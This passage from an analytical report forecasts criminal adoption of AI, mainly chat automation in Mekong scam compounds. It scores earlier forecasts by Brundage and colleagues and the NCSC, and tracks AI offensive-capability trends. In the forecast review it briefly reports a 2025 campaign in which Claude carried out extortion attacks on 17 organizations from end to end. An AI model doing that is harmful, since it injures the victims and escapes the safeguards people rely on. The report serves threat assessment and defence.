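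Adoption could also stall. Of the nine innovations compared earlier, three showed no sign of routine use, and such lists tend to leave out forgotten failures. But a practice that some companies already use is less likely to fail than a new idea. If there is a 30 per cent chance that automated chat stays at its present share, and the four rows of the table are otherwise equally likely, the average forecast is 41 per cent.

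The forecast gives a 70 per cent chance that between 38 and 60 per cent of these operations will automate, and a 30 per cent chance that the share will still be between 5 and 20 per cent. An average alone would hide the gap between these ranges. The chance that more than half of the operations will automate is about 53 per cent.

The last adjustment is for bottlenecks and defenders. Anderson and colleagues offered their framework of barriers, bottlenecks and limits to growth partly to predict which new cybercrimes will succeed, and it makes a good checklist. If messaging platforms closed new accounts faster, for example, fewer companies would find automated chat worthwhile, which would lower the ceiling on adoption. Raids would speed up adoption by making workers more expensive. The forecaster should account for each such effect by changing a specific input, because nobody can check an unexplained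 adjustment to the final number.

### Why adoption is not the same as added losses

Suppose the share of operations with automated chat does rise from 20 to 54 per cent. How much more they steal depends on what automation does for each new adopter:

added losses = present losses × share newly adopting × gain per adopter × (1 − share of the gain taken from rivals)

Assume, for simplicity, that the Mekong industry's $43.8 billion a year all goes to large romance-investment operations of equal size, and that 34 per cent of them newly adopt automated chat. If automation raises each adopter's takings by half, and none of the gain is money that rivals would otherwise have stolen, victims lose another $7.4 billion a year. If it raises takings by a tenth, victims lose another $1.5 billion. If half of that smaller gain would otherwise have gone to rivals, the added loss falls to about $0.7 billion.

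The added loss could also be zero if companies are short of senior specialists and use automation only to employ fewer chat workers. That could reduce trafficking without helping the victims of fraud. Losses can also rise with no change in adoption, for instance if syndicates open more compounds.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues described what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI within about five years. They wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so it would be unfair to mark each one right or wrong, but events since then show where their expectations were too high or too low.

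*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that looked five years ahead, correctly predicted that voice-imitation software would make impersonation easier, and fraudsters were using such software by 2019. The report also expected chatbots to win people's trust in long conversations, and suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. Both became routine in some scam compounds, but only in late 2024, more than a year after the five-year period ended. Later research described in Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* found that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating, especially in areas such as financial crime.

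The ransomware scenario described by Brundage and colleagues was further from what happened. In it, organized criminals in eastern Europe use AI to find software flaws, infect hundreds of millions of devices and force tens of millions of people to pay €300 each. Real gangs concentrated on fewer, richer victims and threatened to publish their data, which did not require AI. Brundage and colleagues also gave Bitcoin ransoms as an example of how quickly cybercriminals adopt new technology, but the first well-known case came four years after Bitcoin appeared, and the practice may have taken up to ten years to become routine.

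Brundage and colleagues cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack. The earliest voice-cloning fraud in the record dates from 2019, around or after the end of that period. But the prediction is hard to score, because attackers could have used AI without anyone noticing and "use" is vague.

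In 2020, Matthew Caldwell and colleagues asked 31 people from universities, government, the police and business to rank possible AI crimes by harm, profit, feasibility and how hard they would be to stop. The Next Web (2020) lists their main concerns as deepfakes, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, blackmail with data harvested online, attacks on AI-controlled systems and fake news. Deepfakes and tailored phishing were good choices, and Caldwell also expected criminals to sell techniques and outsource the harder parts of AI crime. But the group considered crimes up to 15 years ahead without giving a date or probability for any of them, so the ranking would not be wrong even if nobody had used a driverless car as a weapon by the mid-2030s.

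Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes forecasts that are easier to check, because it sets dates and ties words such as "likely" to probability ranges. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. NCSC correctly expected attackers to improve existing methods and to gain most in deceiving people. But it expected advanced uses to depend on good training data, which most offenders lack. The person who extorted 17 organizations in 2025 instead used Claude, an already trained commercial model.

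The assessment also rated how much AI would help different attackers. For moving through a victim's network after a break-in, it predicted no uplift for novices and minimal uplift for organized criminals. Those ratings now look too low, at least for people with some skill. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, more participants with AI than without it reached the internal part of a network from the public part.

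NCSC also wrote that more frequent, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This test could confirm the forecast even if AI had changed nothing. For example, ransomware gangs listed far more victims in 2025, partly because fewer victims paid.

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and predicted that skilled attackers would remain involved. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign that Claude had carried out from end to end. Whether this contradicts the forecast depends on whether the attacks were "advanced" and whether an operator who supplies methods and a scheme for choosing targets counts as involved. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest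 hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a test with no planted flaw. The NCSC called this a "significant step up in cyber capability" and published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The test shows that the technical obstacle is disappearing, but not that criminals have carried out such attacks. One surprise would not prove the forecaster careless, because if "unlikely" means a 30 per cent chance, about three in ten events given that label should happen. The same assessment warned that "technical surprise is likely".

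The NCSC has since published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thinks attackers will probably be using AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC should define "AI-powered" now. Malware that consults a language model during an attack is rare and fairly easy to recognize, but investigators may never learn that a programmer used a chatbot to write ordinary malware.

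These forecasts were mostly right about what AI would make possible, but less accurate about when and how criminals would use it. Brundage and colleagues expected automated conversation a little too early, while the NCSC underestimated how soon AI could carry out long attacks. A forecaster who made both mistakes would overestimate how much crime current models will enable and underestimate what future models will be able to do. The forecasts also tended to overlook changes in business methods, such as double extortion, and the possibility that offenders would subscribe to the same products as everyone else.

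### Whether AI breaks the baseline

The record may be a poor guide if AI differs too much from earlier tools. One difference is that AI improves without any effort by offenders. Zeus needed constant upkeep, but a fraudster who already uses a commercial chatbot gets a better one whenever the company releases a new model.

AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In the earlier compound example, a chatbot was worth buying only if it cost less than about $10 a month per conversation. At Epoch AI's rate, a chatbot that costs $130 a month per conversation today would reach that price in a year. The full cost would probably fall more slowly, because a company also needs telephone numbers, social media accounts and technicians.

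AI agents can also complete longer jobs than before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can finish without help. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Over two years, the length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

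AI agents' ability to complete longer tasks could affect adoption more than lower prices. If an agent can install and maintain tools such as live face-swapping software, the main reason for slow adoption in the record becomes much weaker. Martin reports that in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cybersecurity, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

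The argument for keeping the baseline is that parts of crime depend on other people. An AI agent can fill in forms for a money launderer, but it can't stop the launderer from cheating or a bank from freezing an account. Hughes and colleagues identify administration, cashing out and customer management as barriers to growth, which repeated interference by police and technology companies makes worse. They also note that businesses often copy an early success from one area to another instead of exploring everything a technology can do. Offenders may do the same and leave many possible uses of AI untried.

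Cheaper AI could also bring saturation sooner, because the price falls for every offender at once. A tool can therefore spread faster than any earlier tool in the record and still add little to total losses.

Defenders can use AI too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they control the systems under attack and can change them, but warns that they will need investment to benefit from it.

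That advantage is weaker in fraud, because a bank can monitor its own network but not its customers' private messages. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Benoît Dupont, the lead author of one of the forum studies, expects scammers to profit from AI sooner than malware writers do, because profits from AI-enabled scams are easier to reach and individuals have less AI protection than organizations. Dupont calls this a "very uncertain assessment".

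Past adoption rates are probably a poor guide for tasks that an offender can hand over to AI completely, such as writing first messages or maintaining a fake website, so forecasters should give more weight to fast adoption for those tasks. They should keep the slower rates for anything that needs a launderer, a trusted partner or a victim's continued belief, and should be much more cautious when forecasting losses than when forecasting use.

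The choice of baseline matters most for practices that hardly anyone uses yet, which are also the hardest to measure. With a 60 per cent ceiling and a present share of 20 per cent, the slow rate gives 54 per cent after two years and the fast rate gives 60 per cent. If the present share is 1 per cent, they give 14 and 59 per cent.

### What would change the forecast

Several indicators could show which way adoption is going before anyone has a complete count. Each can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so it helps to list other explanations in advance.

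| Indicator | Change that would suggest larger effects from AI | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements for chat workers | Fewer adverts while takings hold steady | Recruiters have moved to private channels |
| Prices of AI services for fraud | Lower prices and customers who keep renewing | Sellers cut prices because few people want the service |
| Workers per dollar stolen | A lasting fall | Richer victims, or a poor estimate of staff numbers |
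| First-time offenders in court cases | More people with no technical background who took large sums | Police are catching more beginners |
| Forum guides that report success | Independent buyers confirm the results and ask for updates | Sellers praise their own guides under false names |

Job advertisements and workers per dollar are the best guides to whether compounds are replacing staff with automation. By the UN human rights office's figures, the Mekong industry has about seven workers per $1 million of annual revenue. If that fell to four while companies targeted the same kinds of victim, automation would be a likely cause. Court cases and forum guides are better evidence of whether AI helps unskilled individuals. Court cases are most useful when the file records which tools the defendant used and who moved the money.

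Dupont suggests another indicator, the share of criminal products advertised as using AI. Sellers have little reason to hide this, because the claim attracts customers. Dupont adds that "advertising does not mean adoption". Some sellers already relabel old products as AI-enabled, so the share will probably rise before actual use does. According to Help Net Security, Dupont also suggests that defenders watch for sudden growth in scam reports, intercepted messages and new accounts on the platforms that scammers use, particularly when the activity looks coordinated.

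A single indicator should usually change a forecast only modestly. In the example, the chance that automated chat would keep spreading was 70 per cent. Suppose adverts for chat workers then fall by half, and that such a fall is twice as likely if automation is spreading as if it has stalled. The odds rise from 7:3 to 14:3, and the chance from 70 to 82 per cent. If recruiters had moved to private channels, the fall would be about as likely whether automation was spreading or had stalled, and the forecast should stay at 70 per cent.
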